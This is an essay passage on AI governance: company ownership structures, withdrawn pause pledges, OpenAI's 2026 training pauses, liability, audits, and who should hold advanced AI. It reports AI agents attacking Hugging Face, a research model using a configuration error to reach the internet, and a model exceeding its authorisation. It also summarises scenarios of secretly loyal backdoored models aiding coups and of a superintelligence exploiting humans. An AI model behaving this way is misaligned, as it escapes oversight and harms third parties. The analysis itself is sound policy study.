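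A law firm's review later concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the company's finances, so the dispute was not simply between safety and profit. But the directors lost despite having full legal power, because the staff could take most of the company's value elsewhere. Smith's warlord lost his power in the same way when his men left.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped company with a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim on everything above the caps and received about 26 per cent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. It will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Even so, if OpenAI makes the enormous profits that the cap was designed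 for, most will probably go to other shareholders.

The foundation kept its power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, also obtained a condition that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' money, when deciding questions of safety and security. Formally, investors have less say over safety than in an ordinary company. But when the change took effect, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors would mostly have been overruling their own decisions.

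### Who can overrule Anthropic's investors

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it too is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, states that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

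This duty allows directors to show restraint more than it forces them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so others harmed by directors' neglect of the public purpose cannot use this law against them. In a listed company, the shareholders suing need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The directors do gain some protection if they choose safety over profit. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a cost to them.

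Two groups can outvote Anthropic's investors. The first is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. The second is the seven co-founders, who jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that public shareholders cannot outvote the co-founders. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei; it would have to elect directors willing to do so.

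It is less clear who would win if the trust and the founders disagreed. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, concludes from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. If he is right, the outcome would depend on people who own shares, as it did at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading.

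Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, joined in July (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*). The trust's importance may grow as the founders leave. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears.

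Anthropic's structure therefore protects the company from outside investors but relies heavily on founders who have their own ambitions. The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or stopped a product that investors wanted. It may have influenced decisions in private, and its powers can have an effect without being used, as the threat of punishment did in the longer public-goods games. But outsiders can't tell whether that threat is effective until there is an open disagreement.

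### Promises to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. The policy committed Anthropic to pause if the safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026. The news site Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

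OpenAI had already given itself a similar exception. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says publicly that it is doing so. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building human-level AI first and to help it instead, but it has not yet done this for anyone.

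There is a serious argument for such exceptions, because a lone pause does badly in several of the race models and could leave the people who worry most about the danger with less influence over the industry. But people wanted a promise to pause for the moments when rivals are close, since a company far ahead can wait without losing its lead. If every company pauses only when it has a comfortable lead, at most one can pause at a time.

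On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement accusing the company of winning trust with its reputation for safety while retreating from its commitments. According to Mint, the signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and a co-founder of xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre and co-wrote the proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage, has also advised xAI. These connections don't make the accusation false, and the change to the policy is documented.

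Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had compiled a similar list of retreats, and Amodei had answered by listing other steps Anthropic had taken. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that these included delaying a model called Mythos, filtering requests about biology very strictly, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and a dispute with the US defence department. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Strict filtering, for instance, annoys biologists who pay for the product, but it protects the company from blame if someone makes a weapon. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

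### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. In July, AI agents that it was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that its own framework defines as critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both as signs of growing risk. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks, held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes this shift.

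In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and started again on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

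In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that during internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

All three decisions followed an incident or a bad test result, and ordinary self-interest can explain each of them. OpenAI's agents had harmed another company, and OpenAI eventually told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Any of them might complain or sue. Businesses are also unlikely to give an AI agent access to their accounts if it might enter someone else's without permission. Conscience may also have played a part, but the evidence for it would be stronger if OpenAI had paused before anything went wrong or had waited for outsiders to confirm the repairs.

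### The pledges of September

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his view that an extra year or two for safety research could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised to match that. Mowshowitz reads the share filing as confirmation that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

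Employees made a similar appeal in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter is not binding, but its signatories may have more influence than most petitioners. In 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed a decision by the company's board by threatening to leave, and they could use the same threat to demand a slower pace. In 2023, however, the threat also protected the value of their shares.

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. According to the Associated Press, Trump said he would name someone to supervise the accord. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a supervisor could criticise a company that broke its promises but could not fine it under the accord. Calvin's complaints include a remark from Anthropic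 after the signing that "you can't do safety from second place".

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, in a message reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The pledge sounds much like the commitment Anthropic had withdrawn nine months earlier, but it leaves Anthropic to decide when it is confident, whereas the old policy described conditions that outsiders could try to check.

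The table separates what the companies did from what they pledged, and gives the motive that seems to explain each best. The motives, in the last column, are judgements, since nobody outside the companies can observe them directly.

| Step | Done or pledged | Likeliest motive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Done | Fear of losing to rivals |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Done, for two weeks and for 11 days | Fear of liability and of another escape |
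| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Done | Customers' need for a reliable product |
| Evaluators inside companies | Pledged, after a pilot review at OpenAI | Reputation |
| A slower pace across the industry | Pledged, if others agree | Conscience or reputation |
| White House accord | Pledged | Reputation, and perhaps a wish to avoid stricter law |

### Liability and insurance

A company that is indifferent to the harm it does may still try to avoid it if it has to pay for it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had copied from pirate websites, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The same year the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later, though it is hard to say whether the lawsuit or the publicity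 did more to bring about the change.

Catastrophic risk is harder to bring to court than the harms in those cases, where plaintiffs could point to a particular book or a particular child. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Courts usually compensate people for harm that has already happened, and after a catastrophe the company might be unable to pay.

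Anthropic's shares were worth about $2 trillion when trading began, counting those that employees may still receive. Suppose one of its models helped someone cause a pandemic as costly as Covid-19, which cost about $16 trillion. The shareholders could lose the full $2 trillion, but that would be only an eighth of the damage. A company that cared only about its shareholders would therefore spend too little to prevent such a pandemic, even if the courts worked perfectly.

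Insurance can make companies more careful when insurers inspect their customers and charge careless ones more. But International Business Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic told investors the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. Some insurers are also wary of smaller AI risks, and in late 2025 several, including W. R. Berkley, asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from certain policies. If insurers leave the market, they lose their financial reason to inspect AI companies.

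The American nuclear industry found a partial solution. Under a 1957 law, since amended, each operator buys as much private insurance as it can get. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators must contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion, and their liability stops there. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the operators also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because they feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against them all. The institute's ratings affect what operators pay to insure their own property.

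A similar fund would give OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to watch each other. They might be worse at it than electricity companies, which mostly served separate regions and so had little to gain from a neighbour's failure. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival could learn a lot.

### Who pays the auditor?

Legislators have also turned to outside audits, with SB 315 in Illinois and SB 813 and AB 1405 in California. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and let developers use a certificate as a defence in injury lawsuits. Developers who feared liability would have a reason to accept inspection. But they would prefer the most lenient certifier the state allowed, and certifiers could win business by being lenient. Victims might then lose their claims while gaining very little safety.

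AB 1405 would make auditors register with the state and limit their ties to the companies they audit. It would also give people a way to report misconduct.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, suggests that these details matter. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly chose some factories for a different system, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). An auditor was assigned to each of these factories at random, a central fund paid the fees, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

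The White House accord requires an outside auditor, but the Gujarat result suggests that it matters who chooses and pays that auditor. Even an honest auditor could be wrong, because measuring whether an AI model would help a terrorist or deceive its makers is far harder than measuring smoke.

### How much a European fine would hurt

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the maker of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. The power took effect in August 2026.

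Anthropic reported revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the year's total will be $50.2 billion. The largest possible fine in 2027 will then be about $1.5 billion, or about eight days of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Companies and journalists often quote a run rate instead, which multiplies sales from a recent month or quarter to estimate a year's sales. Four times third-quarter sales is $67.8 billion, and 3 per cent of that is about $2 billion. But run rates are unaudited and assume sales will stay at their current level for a year, whereas the law uses actual turnover. The quarterly figures in a share filing are usually unaudited too, though investors can sue if they are materially false.

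Fast growth weakens the fine because the law bases the maximum on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was $2.5 billion. Even if revenue for the full year was twice that, the largest fine in 2026 would be $150 million, less than the company now earns in a day.

Suppose, as an invented example, that skipping a safety measure lets Anthropic release a model a month early and raises that month's revenue by a tenth, or about $570 million. The larger fine, at its maximum of $1.5 billion, would deter the company only if it thought it had at least a 38 per cent chance of paying it. If it thought the chance was lower, it would treat the fine as the price of skipping the measure, as the parents in Haifa did with theirs.

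The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. If Europe provided a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, a year's exclusion would cost the company about $10 billion, more than six times the maximum fine. American fines are much smaller. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter.

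### When safety pays

AI companies have commercial reasons to be careful even without a regulator. Businesses want agents that do what they are told. Anthropic says in its filing that it depends on a limited number of customers, so losing a few would hurt. Skilled employees can leave for a rival they trust more. A disaster could destroy a company worth $2 trillion, along with most of its founders' wealth.

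Anthropic also had enough money to survive a pause of several months. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale and a related private placement raised about $105 billion more. It must pay $69.8 billion for purchases and leases within a year. Its ability to survive a pause supports Amodei's claim that the listing strengthened the company's resolve.

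But Anthropic has also committed to a total of about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic can meet those commitments only by growing quickly, so a long pause would endanger it far more than a short one.

Customers also seem to switch when a rival offers a better model. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter partly because people disliked some of its recent models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He reads Anthropic's IPO filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to build better AI. Anthropic also admits there that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and add safeguards, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS that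 the company was asking investors to fund a race in which "capability could outpace safety".

The two sides of this argument mostly concern different kinds of harm. A model that deletes a customer's files is bad for business, and competition will push companies to fix it. A model that slightly raises the chance of a pandemic may please every customer who uses it, and a company that holds it back loses sales to one that does not. The promise that Anthropic dropped was meant to address the second kind of harm, whereas OpenAI's decisions in 2026 mostly concerned the first kind or harm to organisations that could sue.

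Anthropic's delay of Mythos may be the best example of a company holding back a product because of the danger to other people, even though customers wanted it. But Anthropic's models were then among the strongest available, so the delay is weak evidence of what the company would do if it were behind its competitors.

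## Whether few or many should hold advanced AI

When Anthropic held back Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, it kept the model away from criminals but reserved it for itself and the customers it chose. Every developer of advanced AI faces this dilemma. If anybody can use a model that breaks into computer networks or helps make a pathogen, destructive people can too, but if only a company's leaders or a government can use it, they may gain the power to dominate everyone else.

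The evidence for these dangers is of different kinds. Government testers have watched AI models carry out simulated cyberattacks, and spies have used AI in real ones. Nobody has yet used AI to take over a country, so warnings about that rely on scenarios, supported by the history of ordinary coups. A scenario can show how a seizure of power might work, but it is little help in estimating how likely one is.

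### Coups without soldiers

In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet government tried to take power in Moscow and told an elite unit to prepare to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, that AI could remove this check on coups. Anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, who may refuse to help, leak the plan or do the job badly. If AI can do their work, a plotter needs to control only the AI.

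Davidson and his colleagues describe several ways to get that control. A head of government could replace officers and civil servants with AI systems built to obey him personally, so that nobody in the chain of command could object to an illegal order. A company executive could train a model that behaves normally but is secretly loyal to him, which would be harder to notice. If that model helped to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army that bought them for its drones would unknowingly be arming him. A small group might also gain exclusive use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

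The proposed remedies are meant to make refusal possible again. Developers would train AI to reject requests for help with a coup, and military systems would follow the law rather than one person's orders. Independent auditors would look for secret loyalties. Several bodies, including both the legislature and the executive, would have access to the strongest models so that no single group could outplan the rest.

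The scenario depends on AI doing jobs that people still do. Today's drones need crews, and data centres need electricians and guards. But a plotter inside a country would need only enough obedient machines to hold the capital for a few days, and enough officials willing to go along with whoever seemed to be winning.

World domination would take much more than building superintelligence first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* imagines the first project to do so automating over 99 per cent of the economy, quickly raising its own army and disarming every other military power without bloodshed. The scenario is speculative, as the essay acknowledges, and requires the project to turn better software into factories and weapons before its rivals catch up or attack.

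### Would a secure ruler look after his subjects?

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) gave a reason to fear such a ruler less. He started from a monarchist in an Italian village who said that a king looks after his country as an owner looks after his house. He also considered the warlord Feng Yuxiang, who taxed his territory in 1920s China heavily, yet whom most people there apparently preferred to the roving bandits he suppressed. Olson explained that a roving bandit takes everything and leaves, so nobody bothers to produce much. A "stationary bandit" returns every year. He takes only part of what people make because he wants them to make more, and he protects them from other thieves.

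Olson called this stake in other people's output an encompassing interest. If a ruler collects a third of any increase in national income, he gains by spending a dollar on roads or policing whenever it raises that income by more than three dollars. He would not pay for a project that raised it by only two dollars for each dollar spent, even though the country would benefit. His subjects are therefore worse off than they could be, though far better off than under anarchy.

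Olson saw several ways this interest could fail. A ruler who expects to fall within a year gains by confiscating any property worth more than a year's taxes on it, much as Montesquieu's king would. He can promise not to, but no court can enforce the promise. An absolute ruler also cannot let an independent body choose his successor, because it could use the same power to remove him. His subjects can therefore never be sure what will follow his death. He may also want things other than revenue, and Olson thought autocracy did the most harm through rulers' appetite for military power, prestige and territory. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of Olson's argument assumes the ruler maximises profit, which Stalin and Mao did not.

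AI could give even a patient ruler who cared only about revenue less reason to invest in his people. If a dollar spent on schools raises people's output by four dollars, a ruler who takes a third of it collects $1.33, so he builds the schools. If machines do most of the work and the same dollar raises people's output by only 20 cents, he collects about 7 cents, so he closes them.

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful. He applies Olson's reasoning about human rulers to an all-powerful AI with no concern for people, and finds that it would tax them rather than rob them if it valued the future enough. How much it must value the future depends on what human work is worth, as an invented example shows. Suppose the AI can either tax people for 40 a year, or seize everything for 100 now and get only 10 a year afterwards from people who have stopped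 trying. It will choose taxes if it values next year's income at two-thirds or more of this year's. If human work loses most of its value, so that taxes bring in 5 a year and seizure brings 100 now and 1 a year afterwards, it will choose taxes only if it values next year's income at 96 per cent or more of this year's.

Thompson expects a machine that can live indefinitely to be very patient, which a human dictator may not be. He also expects people to remain useful. Even an AI better at everything would have more valuable things to do than mine zinc, so it would leave the mining to humans. But this ensures only that some work is left for people, and their output might be worth less than the land and energy they use. The United States had over 25 million horses and mules in 1920. They could still have done some work after tractors arrived, but by 1960 only about 3 million were left, because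 most animals' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

Thompson's worst case arises only when people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave for a rival's territory, and the AI cares little about the future. The possibility of leaving is an argument for having several holders, because an AI or a ruler that takes too much loses workers to a neighbour if the neighbour wants them.

Olson also thought that democracy arises when no leader can overpower the others. After the English civil wars of the seventeenth century, no faction could defeat the rest, so they agreed to share power through Parliament. But he added that if each leader controls a separate territory, a balance of power can produce several small autocracies instead. This matters for proposals to spread AI among many holders, because five governments with equally strong AI might restrain one another while each did as it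 liked at home.

### What testers have found

The danger of wide access is easier to study because governments can test models before or after release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing in 2023.

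AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected bank. But attackers have used AI against real targets. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Claude is a closed model, which people can use only through systems run by Anthropic or its partners. Restricted access did not stop the group, but it let Anthropic notice the attack and ban the accounts.

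Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters, alter them and run the model in private. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task but complied when the testers asked again. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American test in which a newer Chinese model helped with offensive hacking without objection.

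The evidence on biology is less direct. AISI reported in late 2025 that leading models gave better advice on laboratory problems than scientists with doctorates, but good advice does not guarantee success at the bench. In a randomised trial with models from mid-2025, novices who could consult AI did not complete a set of laboratory tasks significantly more often than novices who had only the internet. Models have since improved, and no comparable trial of the newer ones seems to have appeared.

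### What a lag of a few months buys

A company can keep a closed model from the public, but it cannot stop others from building an open one that is just as good. Using a broad index of ability, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. For hacking, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in the summer of 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier on short tasks, and a model almost seven months older on the simulated network. AISI gives the network result less weight because it rests on fewer tests.

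The open models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that arguing over who should have Mythos is pointless when free models are so close behind. He is right if the aim is to keep Mythos's abilities from criminals permanently, but a delay can still be valuable if organisations use it to prepare. In the week he was writing, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks.

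Suppose a closed model can find a set of flaws in widely used software, and organisations repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. If an open model could find the same flaws 6 to 10 months later, 26 to 11 per cent of them would remain. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, 41 to 21 per cent would remain. The shorter lag would leave attackers roughly twice as many targets, but most of the flaws would still have been repaired. If nobody began repairs until the open model appeared, keeping the first model closed would have achieved nothing.

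A few months' delay helps defenders much less in biology. Western countries authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was a record, and fitting air filters in every school would take years. AISI warns that its results apply only to hacking. But if open models followed closed ones as quickly in biology, the public could have the dangerous ability well before the defence existed. In Sotos's model, the number of holders would then be permanently higher.

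The lag may not stay this short. If it had held, an open model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. Kimi K3 came out that summer and beat GLM-5.2, but The Decoder reports that it was far behind the leading American models and suggests that distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, may help explain the gap. If developers of open models depend on distillation, keeping the strongest closed models off the market would also slow progress on open ones.

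A short lag is some comfort to people who fear domination, because a leader whose rivals catch up within months has little time to exploit the advantage. But the lag measures only the quality of the models. A company that can run a million copies of a model has more power than a person who runs a downloaded one on a single computer, and both lack the military force of a state.

### Who gets in

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached the level of hacking ability it classes as critical. Axios reported that the company would limit the full hacking tools to a small group of testers. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI plans to admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic had similarly restricted Mythos Preview in April. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to large technology companies, including Amazon,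 Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to several dozen other organisations that maintain important software.

The companies decide who gets access to the model. They have some reason to choose well, since a customer who misused it would embarrass them and might expose them to lawsuits. They also have a reason to favour large firms, which pay more and are easier to vet, though a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need the model just as badly.

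Outside checks mostly concern the models rather than the customers. AISI and its American counterpart can report that a model is dangerous, but this doesn't settle whether a particular bank or government agency should have it. Programmes that keep outsiders away from the full model also do little about the danger Davidson and his colleagues describe, because the company's leaders and some of its staff can still use it. A stricter scheme would record what insiders ask the model to do, require two people to approve sensitive uses, and let someone outside the company read the records.

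### Building the defences first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to make wide access safer instead of restricting it. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Inventors would speed up work on technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over others, such as air filters, early detection of outbreaks and software that can be proved free of certain flaws.

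Defences of this kind work whatever the attacker's motives, so they protect even against the apocalyptic residual. They need not be perfect, but they must be effective enough to pass a threshold. Suppose each person infected with a new virus would pass it to three others. If cleaner air prevents 70 per cent of infections, each case leads to 0.9 new ones and the outbreak dies out. If it prevents only 60 per cent, each case leads to 1.2 and the outbreak grows.

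Buterin relies on people's wish to protect themselves and on inventors' curiosity and pride. But much of the benefit of defensive technology goes to people who don't pay for it. A restaurant owner who installs air filters pays the whole bill, while most of the people she saves from infection never eat there. Without subsidies or building rules, owners will install too few. Some defensive tools can also help attackers, since a program that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can find the same flaws for a thief.

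Defence may also fail to keep up with attack. Buterin allowed for this in a second essay in January 2025, suggesting that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. In one version, AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed a permission every week. So the best-known plan for spreading power widely would, as a last resort, give a few institutions control over computing power.

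### Selling shares to everyone

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving advanced AI with one or more companies and letting the whole world invest in them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly what people can. Governments, including those of America's rivals, could buy shares up to a limit of perhaps 20 per cent per country. The host government would regulate safety and promise not to seize the companies.

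The plan relies on the desire for gain, an approach Montesquieu would have recognised. Rich and influential people in many countries would own shares, so they would oppose any government that tried to confiscate or sabotage the company. Some of its data centres would be abroad, where the company's host government could not reach them. Bostrom also suggests giving digital keys to a group of foreign countries, so that enough of them acting together could shut down the American data centres if the US government broke its word.

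A share in the winner's profits could also make a rival state less desperate to win, and in Roussel and colleagues' model this makes a joint pause easier to sustain. But dividends do not replace military strength. Bostrom accepts that the host might restrict sales of its best AI. He also accepts that fear of this might lead rivals such as China to pursue their own projects, even if they owned shares and were fairly confident that the host would keep its promises.

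Bostrom also answers the complaint that shareholders are mostly rich. He argues that ownership of an American government project would be even less equal, because it would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He puts the project's Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything, at 0.96, compared with about 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares. The argument is fair for profits but less so for control, because a government answers even to voters who own nothing and a company does not.

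Anthropic's share sale spread ownership much more widely than control. Anyone with a brokerage account may now own part of the company, but the founders' special share outvotes the public on most matters. Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and votes widely, though his example allows founders' shares with a thousand votes each.

The plan relies on property rights, which depend on courts and police, so it protects investors only while the state is stronger than the company and obeys its own laws. Those conditions are least secure when the stakes are highest. A government that believed AI would decide a war might seize the company and compensate nobody. A company whose AI could defend it from any government would no longer need to respect its shareholders. Bostrom calls the plan roughly the status quo, and he says in a preamble that he is not putting it forward with very high conviction.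 He also leaves open whether there should be one such company or several. A single company could stop to fix a dangerous model without losing a race, but it would concentrate the power that Davidson and his colleagues fear.

### One project for many countries

Governments could instead build advanced AI together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively prefers a project run by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. The usual model is Intelsat, a body that governments set up in the 1960s to build a satellite network. Members had votes roughly in proportion to their investment in the system and their use of it. The United States dominated Intelsat at first but gradually lost some control.

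Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that an international project would be more likely to lead to a monopoly than regulated private companies would. A monopoly could reduce racing and leave more time for safety work, but it would also make abuse of power easier. Countries would join partly for a share of the benefits and partly out of fear that someone else would get the technology first. A project led by the United Nations would have more legitimacy and be more likely to include China, but it would also require more concessions to authoritarian governments and could get stuck in the Security Council, as the Baruch Plan did.

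The Soviet Union and its allies set up a rival to Intelsat called Intersputnik. That rivalry did no harm, but a race between two projects to build superintelligence might. Members of a joint AI project would therefore have to agree to close their own projects, and outsiders would have to agree as well or face pressure. Bostrom adds that a project with staff from many countries would struggle to keep its models from spies. If the models leaked, many parties would hold them despite the effort to create a monopoly.

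A coup would be harder to carry out from within a joint project than a national one, because officials from several countries would have to conspire and each government would want to know what the others' staff were doing. This mutual suspicion would provide some of the restraint that Madison expected from rival branches of government, as long as every member could inspect the system. This safeguard would fail if the country that housed the data centres could lock the others out.

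### Testing leaders for cruelty

If a few people must hold this power, it matters who they are. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that leaders such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao combined traits that psychologists can study: a readiness to manipulate others, extreme self-regard, a lack of remorse and pleasure in cruelty. People with these traits often want power and can be good at getting it. Althaus and Baumann suggested research into tests for malevolence that are hard to cheat, so that institutions could keep such people out of the most dangerous positions.

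Suppose 5 of 100 candidates for a post are malevolent, and a test correctly excludes four of them while wrongly excluding 10 of the other 95. That leaves 86 candidates, one of them malevolent, so a random choice would pick a malevolent person about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent without the test. The real risk could be higher, because leaders are not chosen at random and the person who fooled the test may also be the best at charming a board or an electorate.

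Dangerous candidates will not volunteer for screening, so it relies on other people's fear of being ruled by someone cruel. Screening therefore has to happen before these candidates gain power. But founders of AI companies have mostly appointed themselves, and a president who controls the examiners can ignore them or use a diagnosis of malevolence to disqualify opponents. A leader can also pass the screening honestly and change later, as the more honest participants did in the experiment on leaders and corruption.

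### Whom the public trusts

Polls show no clear public support for any of the likely holders of advanced AI. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. About as many had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly, so many people must distrust both.

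Pew also asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI, in a survey published in October 2025. In the median country, 55 per cent trusted their own government, 53 per cent the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Regulating AI gives a government less power than owning a superintelligence would, and presumably few respondents were thinking of coups or military robots. The answers still pose a problem for any plan to have a single holder of advanced AI, because the two countries most likely to build the strongest AI are the ones that people elsewhere trust least.
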